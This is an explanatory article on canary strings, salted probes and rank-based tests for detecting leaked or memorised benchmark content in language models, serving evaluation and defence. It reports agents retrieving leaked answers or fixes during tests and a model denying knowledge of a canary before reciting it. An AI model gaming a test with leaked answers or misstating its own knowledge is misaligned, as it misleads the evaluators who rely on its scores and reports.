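# Canary strings and salted probes for detecting memorised or leaked test content in language models

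## How hidden test content reaches a language model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers and outside evaluators give to a language model to measure what it can do. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of inputs, expected outputs and a scoring function that compares the model's outputs with the expected ones. The expected outputs are the answer key, such as a letter in a multiple-choice quiz, a number in a maths problem or a secret phrase at the end of a hacking exercise. A score measures ability only if the model worked without the key. But benchmark makers usually publish their tests on the web, and models learn from the web and search it, so evaluators have to check whether the model had access to the key.

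To check whether test content has reached a language model, an evaluator can hide a unique or random string in the test files and watch for it in the model's output, ask the model to recite the test, or set tasks that an honest solver should fail. The way a language model takes in text explains why these checks might work.

A model's training data is the text it learns from, most of it web pages that developers collect by the trillions of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on what came before it:

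P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training makes a language model assign higher probabilities to the tokens that came next in the training text. A string from the training data therefore tends to get a higher probability than an equally unusual string that was not in the data. An evaluator with access to the probabilities can measure that difference even if the model never outputs the string.

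### Two routes

Here is an invented test question: "A tank holds 340 litres and drains at 8 litres a minute. After how many minutes do 100 litres remain?" The answer in the key is 30.

Suppose someone posts a whole test, including the answers, on a forum. A developer's crawler collects the page, and the developer trains its next model on it. That model then answers one of the questions with "30" because "30" followed the question on the page. This is an example of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

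Run-time leakage occurs when test answers reach a model while it is taking the test, through its prompt, files, tools or web search. For example, suppose a model finished training before anyone wrote a particular test question. The evaluator gives it the question and a folder of working files, but forgets to delete a file called "answers". The model lists the folder, opens the file and replies with the answer it finds there, "30".

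Usage in the literature is looser than this. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified definition, and several groups use "contamination" for both routes. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a write-up from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), use "solution contamination" for cases where the model finds solutions during the test. The distinction matters because the two routes need different defences. The usual way to keep a benchmark out of a model's training data is to use one newer than the model, but CAISI points out that the model can still find the solutions at run time.

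Contamination comes in degrees. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, distinguish three kinds of material that a model may have seen: the guidelines that human annotators followed, the raw text from which someone built the test, and the annotations, meaning the answers. In their view, only exposure to the answers of the test portion invalidates an experiment completely. They also list three stages at which the material can enter: initial training on web text, later fine-tuning on smaller collections, and retraining after deployment, when companies use what users type. A researcher who runs a test through a chat product may therefore be adding it to future training data. Chen and colleagues also count a lightly reworded test item in the training data as contamination, but they acknowledge that others dispute this because it is hard to tell recall of a near-copy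 from reasoning.

Test content can also reach a model at run time, for example through web search. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) logged the sources that three web-searching agents from the company Perplexity retrieved while answering three public benchmarks. On roughly 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark, with answers, from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

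A model can also come across answers without web access. CAISI's evaluators discovered that they had left a solution string in a configuration file of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and that agents had found it. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix past bugs in public software, the project's version history can contain the later fix. The Terminal-Bench team, which runs a benchmark of command-line tasks, reported that some people submitting agents had supplied the answers. One agent carried encrypted solutions inside its program file. Another uploaded the folder of tests for each task during setup, which its developers called an accident. A third fetched solutions from the web and wrote them into the instruction file it builds before starting work.

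Only some of these cases involve bad faith. NIST's *Background* to the CAISI findings (CAISI is part of NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology) says that only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. That seems right, and it makes the word "cheating" less important, because a test that detects leakage establishes that the model was exposed to the test content, while any claim about motive is separate.

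The frequency of run-time leakage depends heavily on the agent and the setting. In CAISI's historical logs, agents succeeded by using leaked solutions in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs and at least 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified runs. Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, audited runs on the related benchmark SWE-bench Pro in 2026 and reported that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. The two audits used different benchmarks and detectors, and Cursor has a competing model, so the gap between their results is weak evidence of a trend.

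### From exposure to memory to score

In Cursor's figures, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the version history was sealed and internet access was restricted. If 63% of its original successes came from retrieved fixes, those fixes accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points, but the score fell by only 14. The model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without the leaked answers.

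A canary string is a unique string that benchmark makers place in their test files so that developers can filter those files out of training data and evaluators can check whether a model has learned the string. A model may learn the string from a web page that quotes it but contains no test items. It may also learn the questions without the string if someone copies them into a blog post and leaves the string out. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists other variants that a canary string in the original file would miss, including a paraphrase of the item, its source document without the question, and a later discussion of the benchmark.

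Memorising a test item does not always raise a model's score. Magar and Schwartz (2022) showed this in *Data Contamination* using BERT, an early and small language model. They mixed labelled test examples into its training text, held back a comparable set, and compared the model's results on the seen and unseen examples. They defined memorisation as how much better the model filled in the correct labels for seen examples straight after training, and exploitation as how much better it performed the actual task on them after fine-tuning. In one configuration, memorisation reached 15% while exploitation stayed under 1%. When the test examples came early in training, however, exploitation rose as high as 17% and exceeded measured memorisation. A direct check of memory can therefore understate how much exposure has raised a score.

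BERT had to pick a label from a short list, but some tests require a model to write out a whole solution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test portion of MATH, a set of competition problems. They tracked the share of correct solutions and the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the reference solutions. A single copy pushed the loss of almost all models below the minimum that the researchers estimated for training with unlimited computing power and no test data. But the share of correct solutions hardly changed up to about ten copies, then jumped to its maximum at around a hundred.

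Those thresholds should not be applied to current systems. The models were tiny by today's standards and could do almost no mathematics when trained without the test content. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but that further training on fresh text reduced this gain, and did so sooner in the larger of the models they compared. Frontier models are larger and trained for longer, so the net effect is hard to predict.

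When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the high scores fell to the level of uncontaminated models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) measures this effect by comparing each model's results on the original wording of an item with its results on a paraphrase, since a model that has the skill should do equally well on both.

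At run time, too, a model may find a test question without finding its answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, sorted leaks in web-searching agents by what the retrieved page contained. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, one agent scored about 62% where it had retrieved the question's text or context without the answer, and about 98% where it had also retrieved the answer. The 62% was below the agent's overall score of 87%, perhaps because the agent searched longest on hard questions. Retrieving the answer does not always raise the score much. Gemini Deep Research, Google's research agent, visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions, but scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

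### Three kinds of sign

An evaluator who cannot inspect the training data, or watch every file and page that a model opens, has to rely on the model's output. One sign of exposure is that a planted marker appears in that output. The marker may be a canary string, the best known of which belongs to the benchmark BIG-bench, or a salt, which is a random value added to test material so that only a system exposed to that copy could know it. An echo is output that repeats hidden material, either exactly or in a recoverable form, such as the same string spelled backwards. "Salted echo" is a descriptive label for the repetition of a salt in a model's output, not an established term with its own literature. A salted probe is a check that looks for the salt in the model's output or behaviour.

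Models can also reproduce test content that nobody marked. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a simple recall probe that gives the model the first 60% of a problem and checks whether it supplies the rest, or even the answer. OpenAI used a more elaborate probe in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. When a model reproduces unmarked content, the result is harder to interpret than when it reproduces a salt. The fixes in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, so a model may know a fix from the project itself without ever having seen the benchmark. Where the model learned the fix makes little difference to the score, but it matters a great deal for working out who leaked what.

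The remaining sign is a score higher than can be expected from a solver without the answer key. Evaluators can use this sign only on tasks where they know that limit; in the extreme case, no faithful solution can pass. SWE-bench Verified accidentally included tasks close to this extreme. OpenAI identified 31 tasks as almost impossible to solve from their descriptions, yet GPT-5.2 solved them. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning included information from the software's release notes about roughly when that parameter was introduced.

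### False alarms and misses

Any of these signs can appear by chance in a clean model, one that has not been exposed to the test material, or fail to appear in an exposed model. A test's false positive rate is the probability that it flags a clean model, and its statistical power is the probability that it flags an exposed one.

Suppose an evaluator screens 1,000 models, gives each its own copy of a test with its own random two-digit salt, and asks each model once for the number. Of these models, 50 have had access to their salt and 950 are clean. A clean model matches its salt with probability 1/100, even if it outputs some numbers more often than others, because the evaluator drew the salt uniformly and independently of the model. The false positive rate is therefore 1%, and about 9.5 clean models will match. If an exposed model repeats its salt 30% of the time, the power is 30% and about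 15 exposed models will match. Although the false positive rate is only 1%, nearly four in ten of the roughly 25 flags are wrong.

A longer salt is an easy way to reduce false flags. With six digits, the expected number among the 950 clean models falls below 0.001. Repeated guessing raises the risk again, since a clean model that gets twenty tries at a two-digit number can reach a 20% chance of a match. A longer salt also doesn't help detect the 35 exposed models that the test missed, and it may cause more misses because a longer string is harder to reproduce.

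Published studies often report error rates in other terms, such as recall and precision. Wang and colleagues report that their detector of leaked answers had 83.3% recall and 100% precision on one medical benchmark, judged against human labels. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector caught, so it estimates power. Precision is the share of flags that were right, and it depends on how many exposed cases there were, as in the example of the 1,000 models. On a larger benchmark, people checked only the flagged cases, so the researchers could calculate precision (94.85%) but not recall.

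The power of a recall probe, meaning its chance of detecting exposure to a test, is usually unknown for closed models because nobody outside the company knows which models saw the test. Sainz and colleagues left open whether a model that cannot recite a benchmark can still have trained on it. Schaeffer and colleagues' results with small models suggest that failure to reproduce the solutions is a poor guide to whether a model saw the test. After training on one copy of the test, the models could write out almost none of the solutions, but the exposure was still detectable in their probabilities.

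## Canary strings and what their reproduction shows

The best-known canary string comes from BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark), a collection of more than 200 language-model tasks published in 2022. The string begins with a warning in capital letters that benchmark data should never appear in training text. An identifier follows in the format of a GUID (globally unique identifier), which has 32 hexadecimal digits in five groups separated by hyphens. Software generates such identifiers at random, so a web page that contains this one almost certainly got it from BIG-bench, directly or through other pages.

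*To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, by Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, reports that every BIG-bench file contains the canary string. The LessWrong post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains that the benchmark's makers also wanted people to include the string when they wrote about the tasks. Including it there lets developers filter out more pages that could give answers away.

### Filtering before training, checking afterwards

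A developer who wants to keep BIG-bench out of a model's training data searches the collected documents for the canary string and drops every document that contains it. The search takes little compute because it looks for one exact sequence of characters, and the developer does not need to know what the tasks are. If the question about the draining tank were in a file with the canary, the filter would drop both the question and its answer.

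After training, someone with no access to the data can ask the model for the canary string. Chen and colleagues regard a canary in a model's output as a strong sign that the model has memorised part of its training data.

*Canary Contamination in GPT-4*, a blog note from October 2024, compares the canary to EICAR and GTUBE, two harmless strings used to test antivirus programs and spam filters. Those strings work because the makers of those tools agreed to react to them. Roberts and colleagues point out that a canary works only if developers know about it and comply, and that there is no way to enforce this. A developer who wants benchmark data in the training set to raise scores can ignore the string, as Chen and colleagues observe. The developer could also delete the string from each file and train on the rest, and an outsider's check for the canary would then find nothing.

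Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, propose a defence that requires less of developers. Benchmark makers put the test in a password-protected archive and publish the password next to it. People can still open the archive, but a crawler collects only scrambled text. They warn that ordinary compression is not enough, because some crawlers unpack compressed files automatically. Encryption does not stop a developer who wants the test, and it fails once somebody reposts the questions in plain text, so they pair it with a licence that forbids distributing altered versions. Outsiders also have nothing to check for later unless the files inside the archive contain a canary.

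### Why later benchmarks extended the string

Suppose a small team publishes a plumbing benchmark with its own canary. Few developers will hear of the benchmark, and fewer will add its string to their filters. If the team instead uses a longer string that contains the whole BIG-bench canary, any filter that already looks for that canary will drop the plumbing files too. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* gives this as the reason many later benchmarks extended the original string. Writers of blog posts about AI evaluation also began to include it.

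When benchmarks share a canary string, a model's reproduction of it is weaker evidence that the model saw any particular one. The model could have learned the shared part from any benchmark or post that uses it, so only the part that the plumbing team added would suggest that it saw the plumbing questions. A benchmark therefore needs the shared part for filtering and its own addition for checking.

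At least one large developer, Anthropic, has used shared canaries to filter training data. It describes the procedure in the system card (a report on the model's tests) released with its Claude Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. Anthropic searched its training data for the BIG-bench canary and for another from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. It removed the documents that contained either string, and in some cases whole collections of associated documents. It gives Terminal-Bench as an example of a benchmark that this protects.

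### How to run the reproduction check

The evaluator first has to rule out run-time leakage, because the BIG-bench canary is easy to find on the web. One user testing Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, began on Meta's chat site and noticed that it had run a web search after the second prompt. The user then moved to a site for comparing models, hoping that no external tools were active there. Since Meta publishes the model's weights, an evaluator with enough hardware could have ruled out a web search by running it on a machine without a network connection. For a closed model, the evaluator has to switch off search and every other tool, and trust that the company's interface applies those settings.

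A canary test is useful only if the prompt contains no part of the string. If a tester pastes in the identifier and asks whether it is the right one, the model can copy it from the prompt. The pasted string could also end up in the next model's training data, unless the company has promised not to train on what users send.

The user who tested Llama first asked what a canary string is, then whether the model had heard of the one in BIG-bench, and then whether it could try to give the string's value. The model denied having specific knowledge of the string but produced it correctly when asked to try. An evaluator who stopped at the denial would have wrongly recorded that the model could not reproduce the string.

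Small changes in the prompt can also affect the result. When the same user asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, about "BIG-BENCH", the model described a benchmark that does not exist. With the usual capitalisation, "BIG-bench", it mostly recognised the benchmark. These were only about half a dozen attempts, but they are reason enough to vary the wording before concluding that a model cannot produce the string.

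The evaluator should then repeat the check in fresh conversations, so that an earlier answer cannot influence a later one. If a model produces the string with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of missing it in *n* attempts is

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of reproducing the string, twenty attempts will all miss it about 36% of the time, and sixty attempts will all miss it about 5% of the time. Repetition helps less when the model has learned to decline requests for the string, because every attempt may then fail for the same reason.

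Finally, the evaluator compares the output with the original character by character, preferably with a program, because models readily invent plausible identifiers. When asked for the canary, GPT-4o mini gave a ten-digit hexadecimal number ending in "C0FFEE", a common programmers' joke. Neither hyphens nor the warning sentence at the start of the BIG-bench string should count towards a match. A model could produce a similar sentence from general knowledge.

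If the identifier was random, the chance of matching it by luck is negligible. A 32-digit GUID has more than 10³⁶ possible values, even if the format fixes a few digits. If evaluators collected a billion guesses from models that had never seen the string, the chance of even one full match would be below 10⁻²⁷. A partial match can also be strong evidence. A random guess gets the first eight digits right about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so a model that gives those eight and then goes wrong has very probably seen the string.

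Shorter markers offer less protection against lucky guesses. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate in hiring, lending and medical triage, uses a marker made of the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and a six-character code. A model could easily guess the name and the word, so only the code offers real protection. If the code is hexadecimal, it has about 16.8 million possible values. That makes a lucky guess very unlikely when an evaluator asks one model one question, but an evaluator who puts many questions to many models should account for the total number of guesses.

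As a control, the evaluator can also use the same prompts to ask for a canary generated after the model's training ended. If the model produces that canary correctly, the test set-up is leaking strings that the model did not learn in training.

### Which models have reproduced it

OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that portions of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training set. It discovered this during its contamination check and left the benchmark out of its published results. The disclosure is better evidence than a recited string because it came from the company that held the training data and concerns the benchmark's content. The footnote does not give the size of the portions or explain how they got past whatever filter OpenAI used.

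*Canary Contamination in GPT-4*, the blog note from October 2024, reports that GPT-4-base reproduced the canary. GPT-4-base is the version of GPT-4 before OpenAI fine-tuned it into a chat assistant. In a separate test of 19 BIG-bench tasks, it perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four: the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (a set of visual puzzles), Simple arithmetic, Diverse Metrics for Social Biases in Language Models, and Convince Me. The note is a second-hand summary and does not give the prompts, but the reported results fit OpenAI's own disclosure and cover parts of the tasks as well as the canary.

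The same note reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, reproduced the string, but it does not test whether that model could recall tasks. The user who tested Llama 3.1 405B remarked that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had needed one fewer prompt. The Llama result comes from a single run of three prompts, on a site where the user could not be certain that tools were off.

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as earlier cases of models reproducing a canary string, and adds two models from November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The post does not describe how these two were prompted or whether web search was off. Both companies offer products that can search the web, so these two reports are weaker evidence than a documented check would be. They also do not apply to later models, whose developers may have changed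 their filters.

### From the string to the tasks

*Canary Contamination in GPT-4* concludes from these results that the models "were training on the test data". This is right for GPT-4, as OpenAI had already disclosed. But the note's only evidence about Claude 3.5 Sonnet is that it reproduced the string, which it could have learned from a forum thread, a paper about contamination or a blog post that included it as a precaution.

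A model is so unlikely to guess a canary string that reproducing one rules out coincidence. However, the reproduction does not show whether the model trained on the task files or only on pages about them.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an evaluator considers it equally likely, before the check, that a model did or did not train on BIG-bench task files. Models that did reproduce the string 90% of the time. Models that saw only discussions reproduce it 60% of the time. After a correct reproduction, the probability that the model trained on the tasks is

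(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

The check has raised the evaluator's estimate of the probability that the model saw the tasks from 50% to 60%. If only 1% of the models that had not seen the tasks reproduced the string, the same result would raise it to almost 99%. The usefulness of the check therefore depends on how often the string appears without the tasks, which is probably very often for the BIG-bench canary.

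*AgentFairBench* divides its test items into a public part and a private part and puts its canary on every private item. It would treat a model's reproduction of the canary as a sign of a leak if the model's developers never had access to the private items. But the canary also appears in the benchmark's public repository and in the paper, so a model could learn it from either without a leak. For its reproduction to indicate a leak, the canary would need to be as secret as the private items.

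Its public items serve as a control. They deliberately carry no canary, so the maintainers can use them to measure how often their detector raises a false alarm. The false-alarm rate covers only accidental matches, so it would not reveal a model that had learned the canary from the paper.

A model may also learn a canary from another model's output. Developers often train new models partly on text that older models wrote, and that text may include the canary. Jacovi and colleagues recommend treating a model trained on another model's data as equally contaminated. This is a sensible precaution when deciding whether to trust a score, but it is less useful for working out what a developer did, because the developer may never have trained the new model on any benchmark files.

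Reproducing the canary string does not by itself show that a model was trained on the tasks, so an evaluator also needs evidence about the tasks themselves. Recall of task code, as in the GPT-4-base test, provides such evidence, but its strength depends on the task. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus was public before BIG-bench existed, so a model could have learned its puzzles from the original source. Recall of code that exists only in a BIG-bench file would be much stronger evidence that the model was trained on that file.

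Reproducing the string does show that the developer's filter did not remove every copy. A perfect filter on the canary would have removed the discussions containing it as well as the task files. How much a failure reveals depends on whether the developer intended to filter on canaries. According to one of its employees, Google chooses not to, so it is unsurprising when a Gemini model reproduces the string. Anthropic's system card describes filtering on this exact string, so if Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced it without web access, the filter missed at least one copy.

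How it got through is unknown. An exact search would miss a copy with a line break in the middle of the identifier, and might also miss a copy in a batch of data that never went through the filter. According to the system card, unusual formatting can hide evaluation documents from Anthropic's filters. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* does not speculate, arguing that no one can reconstruct what happened from the company's public statements.

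A failure to reproduce the string is even harder to interpret. Llama's denial, one prompt before its correct answer, shows that a model's statements about its own knowledge are unreliable. A developer could also train a model to decline requests for canaries, or block them at the output, without changing the training data. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can get around this by checking whether the real string is more probable than random strings of the same form, but most closed models do not offer such access. Jacovi and colleagues warn more generally that methods for inferring training data from the model alone are fragile and prone to misses.

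### Should developers filter on the canary?

The reports about Gemini 3 Pro led to an argument about whether canary filtering is worth doing. Dave Orr, an AI product manager at Google DeepMind, confirmed that Google does not filter on canary strings and uses other methods to keep benchmarks out of its training data. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that those methods are weaker. They would let through, for example, a benchmark that Google did not think to exclude, a blog post that carries the canary and shows a model's step-by-step reasoning on benchmark problems, or a conversation among ornithologists about the right answer to a benchmark question on hummingbirds.

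Orr disagreed in the comments under the post. Google's approach removes text that includes benchmark questions, whether or not the text contains a canary, so he thought it should catch both the hummingbird conversation and the reasoning transcripts. He considered this stronger than filtering on canaries, although he would do both if it were up to him. He admitted that the approach was surely not perfect and limited his claim to Gemini, which he knew about directly.

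Orr's argument about the hummingbirds is the stronger one. Ornithologists discussing a bird question are unlikely to know about canary strings or include one in the thread, so a canary filter would not remove the conversation. A filter on question text would remove it if somebody had quoted the question, but both filters could miss it if they discussed the question in their own words.

Whether the canary helps is less clear for the transcripts. A transcript that quotes the problem in full is easy to match without it. The canary would help with transcripts that start in the middle of the reasoning or reword the problem, but only if whoever published them had included it.

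The most serious objection to Google's approach is that it misses unlisted benchmarks. Matching question text requires a list of questions, and no company can list every small test on the web. A canary filter needs no such list, which is why later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own canary strings. Orr's reply under the post does not address unlisted benchmarks.

| Document on the web | Filter on the canary | Filter on question text |
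|---|---|---|
| Task file with its canary, from a well-known benchmark | Drops it | Drops it |
| Task file with the shared canary, from a benchmark nobody listed | Drops it | Misses it |
| Blog post that quotes a listed question without the canary | Misses it | Drops it |
| Transcript that carries the canary but rewords the question | Drops it | May miss it |
| Reworded question without the canary | Misses it | May miss it |
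| Article about canary strings with no test content | Drops it needlessly | Keeps it |

Anthropic's experience supports using both and shows their limits. Besides filtering on canaries, it removed documents containing five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer test items, it compared sequences of 20 consecutive tokens and dropped any document that shared more than 40% of its sequences with an evaluation. Staff then searched the remaining data by hand, using descriptions of the benchmarks and fragments of questions and answers.

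Even so, reworded questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, remained in the training data, together with official solutions and with answers written by other models. Anthropic noticed the problem when Claude Opus 4.5 gave a correct answer that did not follow from its working. The task was to find a probability as a fraction in lowest terms and add its numerator and denominator. The model made a small counting error and got 27,903/32,768. Those numbers add up to 60,671, but the model wrote that they came to 237, the correct answer. Without the error, the fraction is 27,904/32,768, which reduces to 109/128, and 109 plus 128 is 237. The model had not done that calculation, so Anthropic took the correct answer as a sign of memorisation.

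No canary filter would have caught those copies, because nobody had marked them. Matching question text is the natural remedy for unmarked copies, but Anthropic's matcher had also failed. Jacovi and colleagues had pointed out in 2023 that approximate matching takes a lot of computation to run across a whole training set and finds only the kinds of variation its designers anticipated. Google may have a better matcher than Anthropic, but Orr gave no miss rate for it, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

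Anthropic asked people who write benchmarks to attach canaries to the test files, and people who run them to attach canaries to the models' responses. If they did, a canary filter could catch many of the transcripts that Orr and his critic disagreed about. But the string would also appear on many more pages, so a model's ability to recite it would be even weaker evidence that the model had trained on the tasks.

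## Ranking a secret string against random alternatives

A model that never outputs a canary may still give it an unusually high probability. Suppose the plumbing team hides a random nine-digit number in its test files, and a model trained on those files gives the number a probability of one in a million, a thousand times the average for nine-digit numbers. If an evaluator asks the model for the number 1,000 times, there is only about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. But an evaluator who can read the model's probabilities can see that it gives this number a higher probability than almost all other nine-digit numbers.

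The evaluator gives the model the words that came before the secret number in the file and computes the loss on the number. They do the same for many random nine-digit numbers in the same place, then rank all of them from lowest loss to highest. The alternatives must have the same form as the secret number, because any model gives an ordinary English phrase a lower loss than a run of random digits, whether or not it has seen either.

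### Exposure

This method comes from privacy research. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) asked whether a model trained on private messages might reveal a credit card number. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news, trained a model on it and computed the log-perplexity of every sentence of that form. Log-perplexity is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole sequence, so a lower value means a more probable sentence. The planted sentence had the lowest value, 14.63. The next lowest was 18.56, for a sentence that differed by one digit and was therefore about 15 times less probable.

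Carlini and colleagues turned the rank into a measure called exposure. If R is the set of all strings that the researchers might have planted, and |R| is the number of strings in it, then

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ (rank)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so a planted number that ranks first has an exposure of log₂(10⁹), or about 29.9. If it ranked tenth, its exposure would be about 26.6. Halving the rank adds one point of exposure.

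*Secrets Everywhere* (2026), a study of models that predict people's movements, explains exposure as how much the model reduces the uncertainty of guessing the secret. It treats an exposure of 0 as no memorisation, but 0 means the secret ranked last, which is unusual for a clean model. A middle rank gives an exposure of 1, and clean models average about 1.4. An evaluator should compare a result with that average rather than with 0.

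Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmasking the Secret Code* that a string can rank first and still never appear in the model's output. The ranking compares only strings of one form, while a model that writes freely can continue with something else. Even if it starts a number, it picks one token at a time. Suppose the planted number begins with 7, but the numbers beginning with 1 have a higher total probability. A model that always outputs the most likely next token will start with 1 and never produce the planted number.

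### The chance of a false accusation

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, show that the ranking comes with a limit on its false positive rate. Let X be the set of possible strings and |X| its size. Someone draws the true string uniformly from X, so that every member has the same chance, and the draw is independent of the model. The evaluator flags the model if the true string ranks k-th or better. Then

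false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

This is because a clean model has had no contact with the draw, so ranking all the strings in X by its loss gives the same order whichever string was drawn. At most k strings can hold the first k places, so the chance that a uniform draw lands on one of them is at most k out of |X|. If strings tie, the evaluator gives each the worst of the tied places, which can only make a flag less likely. The argument works for every clean model, including one that assigns much lower loss to round numbers, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how the model was built.

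Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article, which makes a billion identifiers possible. The chance that an article's identifier ranks first among them in a model that wasn't trained on the article is at most one in a billion. If the publisher accepts a false positive rate of 1%, the identifier only has to rank in the top ten million.

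Computing a billion losses is expensive, so an evaluator would normally compare the true string with a random sample from X. Suppose they draw 999 alternatives and the true string has the lowest loss of all. For a clean model, the true string and the 999 others are simply 1,000 draws from the same set, and each has the same chance of coming first. The probability of the result is therefore 1/1,000, or 0.001. In general, if b of m random alternatives do at least as well as the true string,

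p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The secret string's rank among the alternatives gives a p-value, the probability that a clean model would rank it at least as high by chance. With 999 alternatives, the p-value cannot fall below 0.001, however strongly the model has memorised the string. An evaluator who screens 1,000 clean models should therefore expect about one to rank its string first. To flag models at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, the evaluator would need 99,999 alternatives.

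The bound depends on how the evaluator runs the test as well as on how they draw the string. An evaluator who tries ten prompts and reports the best rank has had ten chances of a lucky result. One who keeps redrawing until a string looks right has not drawn uniformly from X. The plumbing team should therefore write down the set, the method of drawing, the prompt and the threshold before it tests any model.

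### Why membership inference has no such bound

Most benchmarks contain no random string, so an evaluator might instead try membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest version flags a text if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. But a model might have a low loss on a question about a draining tank either because it trained on the test or because schoolbooks are full of similar questions.

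The evaluator cannot tell how often this rule would flag a clean model without knowing what loss the same model would have given if its developer had left the question out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider cannot find this out for a large commercial model. The outsider doesn't know what else was in the training data, and could not afford to retrain the model many times even with a full list of that data.

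Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by testing the rule on texts that the model cannot have seen, usually because they appeared after its training data ended. But newer texts mention people and events unknown to the model, which raises their loss. A model trained on neither benchmark may therefore give an old one a lower loss than a new one, and the evaluator would mistake the difference for evidence that the model had trained on the old one.

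Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date removes much of this difference, but it limits the method to texts from a short period. The developer may also have collected the source of those texts a year before the cutoff, in which case the model saw neither group. Stated cutoff dates are not always accurate.

Comparing a published text with drafts that its author kept private is more promising, but it can still wrongly suggest that a model was trained on the text. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne", and a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version with Leo Osborne in it, because the training data would still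 contain articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. Although the name was picked at random, publishing it changed the rest of the training data, so the model is not independent of the choice.

An evaluator cannot reliably estimate the false-positive rate for one fixed text from other unseen texts, even if they are perfectly matched to it. For example, among models that never trained on a certain question, half might give it a loss of 0 and half a loss of 1 by accident of training, while every comparison question always gets a loss of 1. A rule that flags losses below 0.5 would never flag a comparison question, so its estimated false-positive rate would be zero, but it would wrongly flag half of the models that never trained on the question.

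A random canary avoids these difficulties because the randomness in the calculation comes from drawing the canary, which the benchmark's makers control, rather than from training the model. The other strings that could have been drawn are a matched comparison set by construction. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in a web page's code, where a crawler will collect it but people are unlikely to read and quote it.

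The BIG-bench canary does not meet this last condition, because many web pages quote it. For a rank test, the plumbing team needs a string that it never prints in its paper or public documentation.

Zhang and colleagues' argument is about proof, for instance in front of a judge, so a low loss may still be useful to someone with other grounds for suspicion. But ordinary membership inference may provide little evidence even then. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) tested five such methods on a model that had trained once on each of four benchmarks. The methods did no better than chance at separating questions the model had seen from those it had not.

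### How often the string must appear

The bound covers only false positives. The test can still miss a model that trained on the files if the model has not learned the string well enough.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, measured this using data watermarks, which are random changes that the owner of a collection makes to its documents before publishing them. One version adds the same random sequence of characters to the end of every document. The other replaces some letters with Unicode lookalikes, characters from other alphabets that look the same on screen but give the model different tokens. In both cases, the owner compares the model's loss on the true watermark with its loss on other watermarks that the same random procedure might have produced.

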